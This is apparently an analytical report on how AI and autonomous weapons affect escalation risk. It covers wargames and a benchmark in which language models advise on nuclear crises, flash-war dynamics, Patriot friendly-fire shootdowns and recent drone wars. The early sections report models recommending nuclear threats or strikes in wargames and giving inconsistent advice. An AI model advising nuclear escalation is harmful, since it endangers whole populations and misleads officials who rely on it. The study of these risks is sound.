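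Nuclear use was much rarer in a larger test by researchers at CSIS and the company Scale AI. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios written by experts, about half of them on escalation. In the escalation scenarios, each model advised a nuclear-armed state whether to hold back, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model.

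The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so each contained roughly 31 decisions by the two sides. If every decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of the games would include it. The rest of the difference could come from the set-up, since Payne's models were trying to win a crisis that often worsened with each turn, whereas Jensen and colleagues asked their models separate questions.

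The models' advice in the larger test was also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, with the options in random order. In the escalation scenarios, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and something milder in others. On average, the models chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy rather than bias.

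### Judging a rival's intentions

Payne's games also tested how well AI models could predict their opponent's next move. The forecasts were usually fairly good. In open-ended games, Claude's were off by an average of 85 points on a scale where tactical nuclear use began at 450 and all-out war was 1,000. Across the tournament, GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate its opponents' aggression, while Gemini tended to overestimate it.

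The worst mistakes came close to deadlines. With one turn left in a game it was winning, Claude interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a nuclear threat as a sign that GPT-5.2 might back down. Claude predicted a nuclear demonstration at most, but GPT-5.2 threatened an all-out strike and won. In another game, Gemini identified that its opponent's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real attack but did not forecast one.

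Good average performance is therefore weak evidence that a program would notice the one occasion on which a cautious rival changes its behaviour. Human analysts also miss such changes. In 1973 Israeli intelligence dismissed Egyptian preparations for war partly because Egypt had held similar exercises before without attacking.

Intelligence services can also see an attack that nobody is planning. In the early 1980s, the KGB told its officers in Western capitals to look for signs of a coming nuclear strike, such as lights on late at night in government offices. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, said his colleagues sent in alarming reports they did not believe because Moscow had asked for them. Soviet intelligence also had a computer model that compared the superpowers' strength, using some 40,000 weighted pieces of data, to warn when the United States might be tempted to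 attack. Modern software could process far more reports, but it would be no more accurate if the people supplying them wrote what their superiors wanted to read.

### Whether simulations predict real advice

There are good reasons to doubt that a model would recommend nuclear strikes to a real government as often as it orders them in a game. Payne describes his scenarios as deliberately artificial, with victory conditions and fictional states. He told some models that an opportunity might not come again, which encouraged them to act. His models also played leaders, whereas a real system would more likely advise one.

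The multiple-choice test by Jensen and colleagues left out much of what governments do in a crisis, such as consulting allies, negotiating privately or asking for more information. When the researchers let the models reject every option in a sample of the escalation questions, the models did so 19 per cent of the time. A deployed system would also have its own instructions and documents, so it might behave differently from the models tested.

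Neither study compared the models with people. Lamparth and colleagues did so in 2024, using a wargame between the United States and China without nuclear options. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models could be more aggressive than national-security experts, and their responses changed with the scenario. However, the models in that wargame were older, and without a similar comparison for nuclear crises, no one can say whether models that recommend nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of answers do so more often than experts would.

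The inconsistency is harder to dismiss as a product of the game. Jensen and colleagues found that sentences describing a threat to the state's survival and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike made three of the eight models choose nuclear options 4 to 8 percentage points more often. They also cite work by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. If advice depends on such details, the staff officer who writes the question may influence the answer without meaning to. An official who asks once will see a single recommendation and a reason for it, with no sign that asking again might produce a different recommendation. Asking several times and showing the leader all the answers would at least reveal the disagreement.

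The aircraft experiments suggest that some people would follow bad advice, but none of these studies tested how far real officials would follow a language model's advice in a nuclear crisis.

### The case for faster analysis

Software that recognises a launch sooner could give a leader more time to think. Horowitz draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive judgments and slower, deliberate ones. People rely more on intuitive judgments under time pressure, so a few extra minutes could make a hasty response to a false warning less likely. In the crisis example, those minutes might be enough to learn that the radar had detected nothing.

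AI could also look for false alarms directly. Now that the cause of the 1983 error is known, a program could compare every reported launch with the positions of the sun, the clouds and the satellite, and warn the officer if their alignment could have produced a similar reflection. It would not get tired, and could check many other known causes of error within seconds. People would still have to recognise causes that nobody had yet discovered.

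Horowitz also doubts that armed forces would be careless with warning software, because they already prefer reliable systems and leaders want to keep control over nuclear weapons.

However, a government may not use the time it gains to think. Horowitz warns that if AI speeds up conventional war, leaders may fear losing before they can make a considered decision about nuclear weapons, and may prepare to launch them more quickly. Faster missiles could also cancel out the time saved by faster software. Extra time is most useful to a government whose nuclear forces would survive an attack, because it could wait for more evidence and still retaliate if the alarm turned out to be real.

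## Fast interactions between autonomous weapons

An officer who receives a missile warning usually has at least a few minutes to look for other evidence of an attack, while two autonomous weapons that meet at close range may have a second or less. Some scholars fear that such weapons could start a battle before any person had decided to fight, which they call a "flash war" after the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists flash war among the new risks that the literature expects from military AI.

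### From a false sign to a real attack

Altmann and Sauer consider the danger in a severe political crisis, when two states both think war could break out. Suppose each has sent a swarm of armed drones to patrol the same strait, and the swarms are sometimes only a few hundred metres apart. At that range, a drone under attack has no time to ask for instructions, and a swarm that waits may lose the ability to respond. Each side has therefore programmed its swarm to evade or shoot back at the first sign of attack.

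Suppose two states, A and B, have drone swarms patrolling near each other. One of A's drones swerves to avoid a gull, and B's software misclassifies the turn as the start of an attack and fires. A's software correctly detects the shot and returns fire. B's swarm now detects real shots too, and nearby ships that share its data may join in. By the time an officer on either side reads the first alert, both have lost drones. B's records list the turn as an attack by A, and A's records show that B fired first, so each government can sincerely blame the other.

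The first shot is accidental escalation, but somebody deliberately chose the rule to return fire, so what follows is closer to inadvertent escalation.

Harmless programs have already produced runaway interactions of this kind. Altmann and Sauer cite a biology textbook whose price on Amazon rose to $23.7 million in 2011. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times a competitor's, and the competitor's program set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's. Each rule made sense on its own, but together they raised the price by about 27 per cent a round. At that rate, the price of a $100 book passes $23 million after 52 rounds. Nobody bought the book, and one of the sellers eventually intervened.

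Whether an exchange of fire between autonomous weapons grows or dies out depends on r, the average number of further attacks that each attack provokes. If r is below 1, one false engagement leads on average to a total of 1/(1 − r) attacks, including the first. That is two attacks if r is 0.5 and ten if r is 0.9. If r is above 1, the exchange can keep growing until the weapons run out or people stop it, but it can also die out by chance. For example, if r is 1.5 and the number of responses to each attack follows a Poisson distribution, about four exchanges in ten die out this way. Nobody has measured r for real weapons. It would depend on how close the forces are, what their software treats as an attack, and how many other weapons receive the same data.

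The mechanism also requires both sides to have autonomous weapons, as Altmann and Sauer accept.

### Why neither side can test the interaction

A country can test its own swarm against a simulated enemy, but the outcome of a real encounter depends on both sides' software. No government will hand over its weapons' code, because a rival could use it to find the weapons' weaknesses. If each side's program could be in any of 1,000 relevant states, there would be a million possible combinations, and each side would know only the 1,000 states of its own program.

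Armed forces can learn something about a rival's autonomous weapons from captured drones and from watching its patrols. But the rival may keep its wartime settings switched off until a crisis, and it can change its software overnight, so a year of peaceful encounters is weak evidence of how its weapons will behave in the next one. Altmann and Sauer conclude that nobody could test these interactions beforehand or work out every possible outcome. Weapons that learn as they operate would be even harder to predict.

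### How rare errors add up

A very reliable system can still make a mistake somewhere if it has enough opportunities. If the chance of a false engagement in one encounter is p, the chance of at least one in n independent encounters is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose p is 1 in 100,000 and the two sides' weapons meet 1,000 times a day. Over 30 days they meet 30,000 times, and the chance of at least one false engagement is about 26 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for more reliable weapons.

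| Chance of a false engagement per encounter | At least one in 30 days | At least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 26% | 97% |
| 1 in 1 million | 3% | 31% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.3% | 4% |

These figures are illustrative, since no public data exist on how often such weapons would meet or how often they would err. A single false engagement would not necessarily start a war. Iran shot down a large American drone in 2019, and no war followed. The calculation therefore estimates only how often the first step of a flash war might occur.

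To keep the yearly chance of an error below 1 per cent at this rate of encounters, the weapons would have to err less than once in about 36 million encounters. An army would need some 109 million trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident of that. At 1,000 a day, the trials would take about 300 years. A simulation could run them much faster, but the army would have to make assumptions about how the rival's weapons behave.

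The formula also assumes that encounters are independent, although every drone in a swarm may run the same program. A faulty update or an unusual reflection off the sea could make many of them err at the same time. If false engagements always came in batches of ten, with the same long-run average, the chance of at least one batch in 30 days would be about 3 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for independent errors. But ten drones opening fire together would look much more like a planned attack than a single drone firing.

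### The 2010 flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The collapse began in a nervous market, when a fund manager's program started selling a very large number of E-Mini contracts, whose value follows a leading index of American shares. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2.32 and 2.45 in the afternoon. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and resell within seconds, bought some of them and then rapidly traded them back and forth among themselves. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law puts the market's losses at roughly $1 trillion and sees a close parallel with military systems that might drive each other into a conflict.

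*The Flash Crash*, an analysis of detailed trading records, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded much as they had on the three previous days. By contrast, in a survey it cites, over 80 per cent of American retail financial advisers mainly blamed computers and high-frequency trading. Defense One (2015) overstates the trading programs' role when it describes them as having in effect "decided" their own course. The crash is better evidence that fast programs can amplify a shock than that they can create one. Amplification would be enough for a flash war, because a false sign of attack would supply the shock.

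At 2.45 and 28 seconds, an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause gave buyers time to return. CME has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the rebound also starts at that moment in early slides from the American regulators (SEC (2010)). Prices rose even though the fund manager's program kept selling until 2.51.

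Battlefields have no equivalent of the circuit breakers that pause trading for everyone in a market at once, as Paul Scharre points out in Foreign Policy (2018). The analogy with markets is weakest here, and war looks more dangerous as a result. Altmann and Sauer explain that no authority stands over states in the way an exchange has authority over all its traders. A government could build a pause into its own weapons, so that they stopped firing after, say, five engagements in a minute until an officer restarted them. But if the enemy's weapons didn't pause too, the government's swarm would be an easy target.

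Physical distance makes war slower than trading, however. An order to sell crosses the market in a fraction of a second, but a drone flying at 200 km/h needs 18 seconds to cover a kilometre, and a swarm that is out of ammunition must return to base to reload. The first exchange might last seconds, but a campaign with aircraft and ships would take hours or days, and leaders could still stop it. The more realistic fear is that a brief clash between machines leaves two governments in a worse crisis, with forces dead or missing and contradictory records of who started the clash.

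### Patriot batteries in Iraq

Highly automated weapons have already fired in response to false alarms. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April (FlightGlobal, 2004).

The Tornado was descending towards its base without a working identification signal. The Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew fired in self-defence. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the British inquiry found that the computer's criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and that they should have been tighter, given what Iraq was known to have. The inquiry also thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited.

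The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, investigated the Patriot's performance in 2003 and 2004. MIT Technology Review quotes its finding that the batteries' procedures were "largely automatic" and that operators had learned to trust the software, an arrangement suited to heavy missile attacks. The batteries also had little or no contact with the radar planes tracking friendly aircraft. According to SpaceNews, the board concluded that the Patriot had too much autonomy and that its crews should have had a larger role in choosing targets.

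Rare errors also added up in this case. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and the board estimated that Patriot batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Two mistaken shootdowns in two million observations, for example, would be an error rate of one in a million.

Researchers disagree about where the fault lay. An Army team examined the crews' "unwarranted trust in automation", according to *Not by Widgets Alone* in Armed Forces Journal. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the problem to how armed forces buy systems and develop their software. On either account, having a crew who could have held fire did not prevent the deaths.

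A third incident comes closer to a flash war. A Patriot system mistakenly targeted an American F-16, and the F-16 responded by firing on the Patriot's radar. The exchange went no further, and both belonged to the same armed forces, which could investigate together afterwards, an advantage that rivals in a crisis would not have. But a pilot decided to shoot, so the case shows that people, too, may answer a machine's mistake with force. None of the three incidents involved autonomous weapons on opposing sides.

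### Wargames with autonomous systems

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, draws on a wargame about escalation at machine speed. The game was set in a future where China was the dominant power in its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four countries had AI and autonomous systems.

The players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems, and they changed the settings during the conflict to signal resolve. Signalling this way is risky because greater autonomy removes people from decisions when a mistake would matter most, and a rival may not be able to see the setting.

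The game escalated until people died, which "really raised the temperature", Wong says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). She and her colleagues had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. The machines escalated in ways that the humans did not expect and could not manage. The report concludes that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. It also predicts that machines will be worse than people at understanding an opponent's signals, especially signals that the opponent wants to de-escalate.

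RAND describes the work as exploratory. A single game can show a plausible route to escalation, but not how likely it is. The "machines" also behaved according to the assumptions of the people running the game. There was no second game in which people controlled everything, so it is hard to know how much of the escalation came from autonomy.

Later games have looked at related questions. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, adapted a commercial tabletop game to include remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles. They studied how well the vehicles fought in small land battles, not whether a crisis escalated. CNAS and the Hoover Institution ran a tabletop game about encounters between American and Chinese uncrewed vehicles in the Pacific. Breaking Defense reports that the resulting study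 recommended that the US government take the lead on rules for avoiding collisions.

Another RAND study, on technology and deterrence more broadly, found that a single technology usually enables a failure of deterrence but is rarely its main cause. According to the study, the risk is greatest when several technologies together worsen older sources of conflict. By this reasoning, a false engagement would be most dangerous between states already close to war.

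### Fear of losing quickly

Horowitz's article *When Speed Kills* (2019) connects these accidents to choices that leaders make much earlier. According to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, he concentrates on two features of autonomous weapons, their potential to operate faster and their potential to reduce human control over choices in battle. Speed helps the winning side, but it also means a state could lose sooner. For this reason Horowitz saw a potentially "large risk" to crisis stability from autonomy in conventional forces, according to *Risky Business* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit group.

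A simple calculation shows how fear of a quick defeat encourages delegation. Suppose a commander must decide in advance how sure the software should be before it fires without asking. If the attack is real, waiting for a person to approve costs D. If it is not, firing costs F. With s as the probability that the attack is real, firing at once looks better when

s × D > (1 − s) × F, which is the same as s > F / (F + D).

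If the harm from a false engagement (F) is 100 and the harm from a short delay (D) is only 10, the software should be at least 91 per cent sure before it engages. If the commander thinks the delay could lose him much of the fleet, and D is 100, 50 per cent is enough. If D is 400, 20 per cent is enough. The commander's fear lowers the standard of evidence even if the rival's weapons are slower than he believes. A rival that suspects this has reason to fear false engagements more, and to delegate more to its own software.

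In his 2026 article, Horowitz notes that other fast weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, also leave less time for decisions. He thinks AI differs because it combines speed with the risk of automation bias.

Horowitz also gives reasons to doubt that the pressure to delegate will prevail. Leaders dislike limiting their own options in a conflict, and governments have long planned for conventional wars that go badly and leave little time. *When Speed Kills* is a theoretical argument supported by historical examples, so it cannot show which tendency is stronger.

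### Slowing the exchange

Armed forces could reduce the danger without giving up autonomous weapons, starting with slower rules of engagement. Weapons could be programmed to move away before firing, wait for a second sensor to confirm an attack, or respond only after a few drones have been lost. Supporters of autonomous weapons point out that a machine has no instinct for self-preservation, so it can hold fire when a frightened soldier might not. Waiting is easier with cheap drones, because losing three of them matters less than losing a ship. The Tornado case suggests that even a short wait can be enough to correct a mistake. But a rival that learned of the rule could plan a first salvo large enough to destroy everything that could respond.

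Keeping the two sides' forces apart gives people more time to react and reduces the number of encounters. To give an officer five minutes' warning, a force would have to stay about 17 km from drones flying at 200 km/h, or 300 km from missiles travelling at a kilometre a second. Separation is therefore practical against slow drones but not against fast missiles in a narrow sea. After the Patriot shootdowns, an Army briefing recommended safe areas for friendly aircraft (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003). Allies can set such areas by order, but rivals would have to agree on them or respect them tacitly. Altmann and Sauer considered an agreement to limit or prevent encounters between swarms, but thought states would probably refuse because they would lose too much military capability.

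A third option is to let machines defend themselves but require human approval before they escalate. A drone might be allowed to fire on another drone that had attacked it, but need an officer's order to attack a crewed ship or a target on land. It would be sensible to require approval before attacks that could kill people, since the first human deaths changed the course of the RAND game. Defense One calls the person who gives this approval a "human circuit breaker". The arrangement fails if the software is allowed to act alone when jamming cuts its link to the officer, or if the officer approves whatever the machine proposes. It also depends on sensors that can tell a crewed vessel from an uncrewed one.

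These measures would do little without commanders' support, but commanders generally prefer weapons that they can predict and control. The Army reacted this way in 2003, when its briefing recommended operating the Patriot manually and making every effort to "avoid autonomous fire units". Yet the Army had chosen automatic operation because a crew may be too slow to stop a large missile attack. The Patriot also seems to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles during the invasion, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. Commanders who expect a large missile attack may want control and still conclude that they have to give it up.

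## How uncrewed weapons change the decision to use force

Most wars, unlike a flash war, begin because a government decides to attack, and uncrewed weapons could affect that decision too. Altmann and Sauer expect them to make planned attacks, including surprise attacks, more tempting because they keep the attacker's soldiers out of danger, can be cheap enough to lose, and are hard to stop in swarms. Altmann and Sauer think this combination gives a state a strong incentive to attack first, although they don't consider any one of these features radically new and accept that governments won't necessarily use a weapon more often because it is cheap.

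Nearly all the evidence comes from remotely piloted drones. Like autonomous weapons, these have nobody on board, so the evidence should be a fair guide to how keeping soldiers out of danger affects the decision to use force. It is less useful for predicting the effect of swarms, which depend on software to do the work of hundreds of pilots.

### Fewer casualties for the attacker

*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) argues that replacing soldiers with machines makes offensive war politically easier. A strong state that attacks a weak one loses fewer soldiers, so its leaders face less opposition at home. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also expect more small clashes between equally powerful states, and any of these clashes could grow into a larger war. They think this would happen even if the weapons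 killed no more civilians than human soldiers do, and that it would get worse as the weapons improved. More frequent wars could also cancel out the lives saved in each one. If uncrewed weapons cut the deaths in a typical intervention by three-quarters, but governments intervened five times as often, total deaths would rise by a quarter.

Sparing soldiers by using drones is most likely to encourage attacks on states that can't hit back. Suppose a government values victory at 50 and gives itself a 60 per cent chance of winning, so it expects to gain 30. It counts equipment as a loss of 10 and the deaths of its soldiers as a loss of 25, a total of 35, so it stays at peace. If drones reduce the loss from deaths to 5, the total falls to 15 and attacking looks worthwhile. But drones do nothing to protect the attacker's cities. If the enemy's retaliation would do another 20 in damage, the total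 is 35 again and the government holds back.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect weak states to look for other ways to hit back, such as terrorism and assassination, because they could no longer deter an invader by killing its troops. They recommend that armies keep a substantial human presence on the battlefield, so that an aggressor still suffers casualties. Few governments are likely to put their own soldiers at risk for that reason.

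In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg cites studies in which American presidents, security officials and the public were more willing to deploy drones than crewed aircraft. He also cites research suggesting that the public cares more about a war's purpose and chances of success than about casualties. If so, reducing casualties by using drones won't be enough to win public support for a war that seems pointless.

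### How states respond to losing a drone

Lin-Greenberg's own research concerns what happens afterwards. He recruited 28 people with military experience for wargames about a crisis between Dakastan, a fictional American ally, and its neighbour Katunia, which has just shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan. The players formed seven teams, each acting as a US military planning cell, and had 30 minutes to recommend a response. Four teams were told that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three that it was a crewed MC-12 and all four people on board had died. The scenario was otherwise identical.

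None of the four drone teams recommended attacking Katunia, but all three teams that had lost a crew did. Two of those three also wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. The drone teams preferred measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force. One drone team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator", while an army colonel on a team that had lost a crew said "The gloves are off". The drone teams still wanted to respond because they feared that doing nothing would invite more attacks.

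Seven games are too few to measure the size of the effect, but chance is an unlikely explanation. If the type of aircraft made no difference, and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, random assignment would put exactly those three in the crewed group only once in 35 times. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued, so deaths alone don't explain the difference.

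Real incidents fit this pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. After Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone in 2019, the United States retaliated with a cyberattack. President Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been on board.

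However, the experiments tested reactions to losing a drone, not to being attacked by one. If a drone kills a country's soldiers, that country's government has as much reason to retaliate as if a pilot had killed them. Lin-Greenberg's players were all American, faced no live opponent and lost only one aircraft. He expects that repeated losses could provoke a harsher response, especially from a state with few drones. In another wargame, he found that restraint has a drawback, because leaders who expect little retaliation may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones.

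In his later book, *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) concludes that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate. According to the MIT Security Studies Program's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he describes drone incidents as new rungs on the escalation ladder that let states act without moving directly to a larger fight.

If drones make armed incidents more frequent but less likely to escalate, their overall effect on the risk of war depends on which change is larger. Suppose two rivals have two armed incidents a year, each with a 5 per cent chance of leading to war, so they can expect a war about once a decade. If drones increase the number of incidents to ten a year and reduce the risk in each to 0.5 per cent, the rivals can expect a war about every 20 years. If the risk falls only to 2 per cent, they can expect one about every five years.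 No one has measured these numbers for any pair of states.

### Whether swarms favour the attacker

Suppose an air base can shoot down 50 drones before its guns and missiles need reloading. If 40 drones attack, the base suffers no damage. If five times as many attack together, 150 of the 200 get through. If one in ten of those destroys an aircraft, the base loses 15.

Timing matters as much as numbers, because the base can stop all 200 drones if they arrive in four groups of 50 with enough time between groups to reload. Shared software helps a swarm arrive all at once and from many directions, without a pilot for each drone. But Altmann and Sauer expect very small drones to carry only a few hundred grams of explosive and little battery power, so a larger aircraft might have to bring them close to the target. The drones could wreck a parked bomber or a radar antenna, or kill a political leader,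 but they couldn't break open a missile silo.

The defender can also buy more weapons. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) found that in some kinds of conflict, increasing both sides' forces in the same proportion helps the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern it calls "offensive-then-defensive scaling". When both forces are small, the defender has to leave gaps, and a larger attacking force can exploit more of them. Eventually, the defender has enough to cover everything. For example, an army can go round a wall along half a border, so a complete wall is much more than twice as useful.

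Garfinkel and Dafoe also give an example from hacking. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find x of them at random. The attacker can use only those that the defender has missed, which on average is

x × (10 − x) / 10.

If each side finds two of the ten flaws, the attacker can use 1.6 of them on average. That number rises to 2.5 if each finds five, falls to 1.6 if each finds eight, and reaches zero if each finds all ten.

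Missile defence probably doesn't follow this pattern. If A missiles attack a ship that fires D interceptors, each interceptor has a probability P of destroying its target, and each surviving missile has a probability Q of hitting the ship, the expected number of hits is

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A).

With P at 0.8, Q at 0.5 and two interceptors for each missile, ten missiles score 0.2 hits on average, and 1,000 missiles score 20. The ship is almost certain to sink in the larger attack, even though the ratio of interceptors to missiles is the same. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could ever fire enough interceptors to block every path, because the interceptors would get in each other's way.

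Defending drones might do better than interceptors because they could hover around the target, coordinate their positions and destroy several attackers one after another. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore think it plausible, though far from certain, that very large swarms on both sides would eventually favour the defender. Until then, attackers could have the advantage wherever defences are thin.

Other researchers see advantages for defenders even now. Zachary Kallenborn observes in *Swords and Shields* that most autonomous weapons so far have been for tactical defence. Defensive weapons are cheaper because they don't have to travel and can operate on familiar ground. The defender can also arrange that ground to confuse the attacker's software. In *Will the Drone Always Get Through? Offensive Myths and Defensive Realities*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues criticise earlier writers for assuming,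 without testing it, that new technologies favour attack.

The war in Ukraine hasn't settled whether drones favour attackers or defenders. The US Army War College's *Drones and the Changing Character of War* says that both sides of the debate have found support in it. One reason is that attackers have different aims. Drones help a state to damage targets far behind the front, but they also make it harder for an army to advance without being seen and hit, which may make conquest harder. Cogan and Panda, in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, argue that drones could help Taiwan by increasing an invader's losses. Taiwan would have to buy them at a reasonable cost, keep its factories running in wartime and overcome Chinese countermeasures.

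### Ukraine's raid on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with small drones that its agents had smuggled into the country. Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) reports Ukraine's claim that 117 drones damaged or destroyed 41 aircraft. Ukrainian officials later said that at least 13 of these were destroyed, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers*. *Beyond borders, Below Thresholds* (Gough, 2025) puts the number struck lower, at around 15, and TechRadar's *One year ago, Ukraine launched Operation Spiderweb* says that Russia admits 11 losses. Janes identified four destroyed Tu-95MS bombers at one base in satellite radar images. Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* calculates that losing about 20 bombers would reduce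 Russia's strategic bomber fleet by 18 per cent.

Accounts also differ on how much autonomy the drones had. American University's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider Web upended traditional rules of war* (2025) describes them as remote-controlled by operators miles away. Xataka On's *We Suspected the Ukrainian Drone Strike Was Destructive* adds that drones that lost their signal continued on a preset route. Grey Dynamics' *Operation Spiderweb* argues that Ukraine probably didn't fly them manually, partly because it had no operators nearby. But the drones used Russia's mobile phone network, according to Stanford FSI's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, so pilots didn't need to be nearby. Most likely, people flew the drones, with software as a backup. The raid is therefore good evidence about cheap uncrewed weapons but weak evidence about weapons that choose their own targets.

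Operation Spider's Web also required more than cheap drones. The 117 drones would have cost less than $60,000 at $500 each, a price that Stanford FSI quotes from an analyst. But preparations reportedly took more than 18 months, and agents had to smuggle in the drones, launchers and explosives, as CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* describes. Those agents took serious risks, even though no pilot did. CSIS's *Relative Superiority in the Drone Age* treats the raid as a special operation, and a state that can buy the same drones may not be able to repeat it.

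The Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers can carry nuclear or conventional cruise missiles, and Russia was using them for conventional attacks on Ukraine. Missile Matters notes that some were already fuelled, so Russia probably intended to use them within a day. Ukraine didn't attack Russia's missile silos, mobile launchers or submarines, and the raid left Russia's ability to retaliate intact. PISM, a Polish research institute, expected the losses to have little effect on Russia's use of bombers to intimidate NATO.

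Russia had long said that a conventional attack on its strategic forces could provoke a nuclear response, but this did not deter Ukraine. Kirill Dmitriev, the head of Russia's sovereign wealth fund, claimed that the raid had made a third world war more likely, according to the National Security Journal. But Russia responded with conventional weapons, launching heavy missile and drone attacks over the following days on Ukrainian cities, which it had been bombing for years. Repeated strikes deep inside Russia forced it to move air defences to its rear areas, according to *Ukraine's Deep Strikes Challenge Russian Strategic Depth* (Hayward, 2025).

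The raid proves that small drones can destroy part of a major power's nuclear forces, and that a nuclear response doesn't follow automatically. But a single case is little evidence of the odds of such a response. Even if one raid in five led to nuclear use, any given raid would probably pass without it. Russia also had no reason to fear that Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, would follow up with a nuclear first strike. It might have reacted very differently to the same raid by the United States. The longer-term effects are also uncertain. The Carnegie Endowment warned soon afterwards that, without working arms-control arrangements, others would find it hard to know how Russia's nuclear forces would develop.

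### Drones between India and Pakistan

A few weeks earlier, India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, had attacked each other with drones on a large scale. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. Pakistan said it had shot down five Indian aircraft, and India later acknowledged losing some. Over the next few days, both sides sent drones across the border.

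The figures come from the two armed forces, each describing the other's actions. Pakistan's military said on 8 May that it had shot down 25 Israeli-made Harop loitering munitions. India's military said that Pakistan sent 300 to 400 drones to 36 locations the following night, probably to test air defences and collect intelligence. That averages about 8 to 11 drones per location, which is more like widespread probing than an attempt to saturate a single base's defences.

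It is unclear how autonomous these drones were. A Harop can home in on a radar by itself, like the older Harpy, but it also has a camera that lets an operator choose a target or call off an attack. India said it had disabled an air-defence system in Lahore, but did not say publicly whether a person or a machine had selected the target. Most of the other drones were probably under remote control or following preset routes.

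The fighting came closer to involving nuclear forces as it escalated. On 10 May India fired missiles at several Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan, which is near the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. India denied attacking nuclear sites, and there is no public evidence that it damaged any warheads. Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons, but the defence minister then denied that one was planned. Pakistan attacked Indian bases the same day, and a ceasefire followed within hours.

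The sequence supports two opposite interpretations. Drones may have delayed worse attacks by giving both governments a way to retaliate without risking more pilots. Or they may have kept the exchange going until it reached the air bases. Only a comparison with a similar crisis without drones could show which is right. The case does show that a large exchange of drones between nuclear powers can spread beyond drones without leading to nuclear war. The next such crisis could also involve other powers. Kempkey and colleagues consider India and Pakistan a high-risk pair because opposing great powers now back them for the first time.

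### Conventional attacks on nuclear forces

The most dangerous uses of uncrewed weapons may be conventional attacks that weaken an enemy's nuclear forces, intentionally or not. Many of the most likely targets, such as bombers, radars and command centres, serve both conventional and nuclear forces. The physicist James Acton calls this overlap "entanglement".

In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a target of this kind, a radar station at Armavir in southern Russia that is part of Russia's system for detecting incoming nuclear missiles. Russia still had other warning radars, and it did not respond with nuclear weapons. A similar attack during a crisis between Russia and the United States would be far more alarming, because the United States has the missiles that such a radar is meant to detect.

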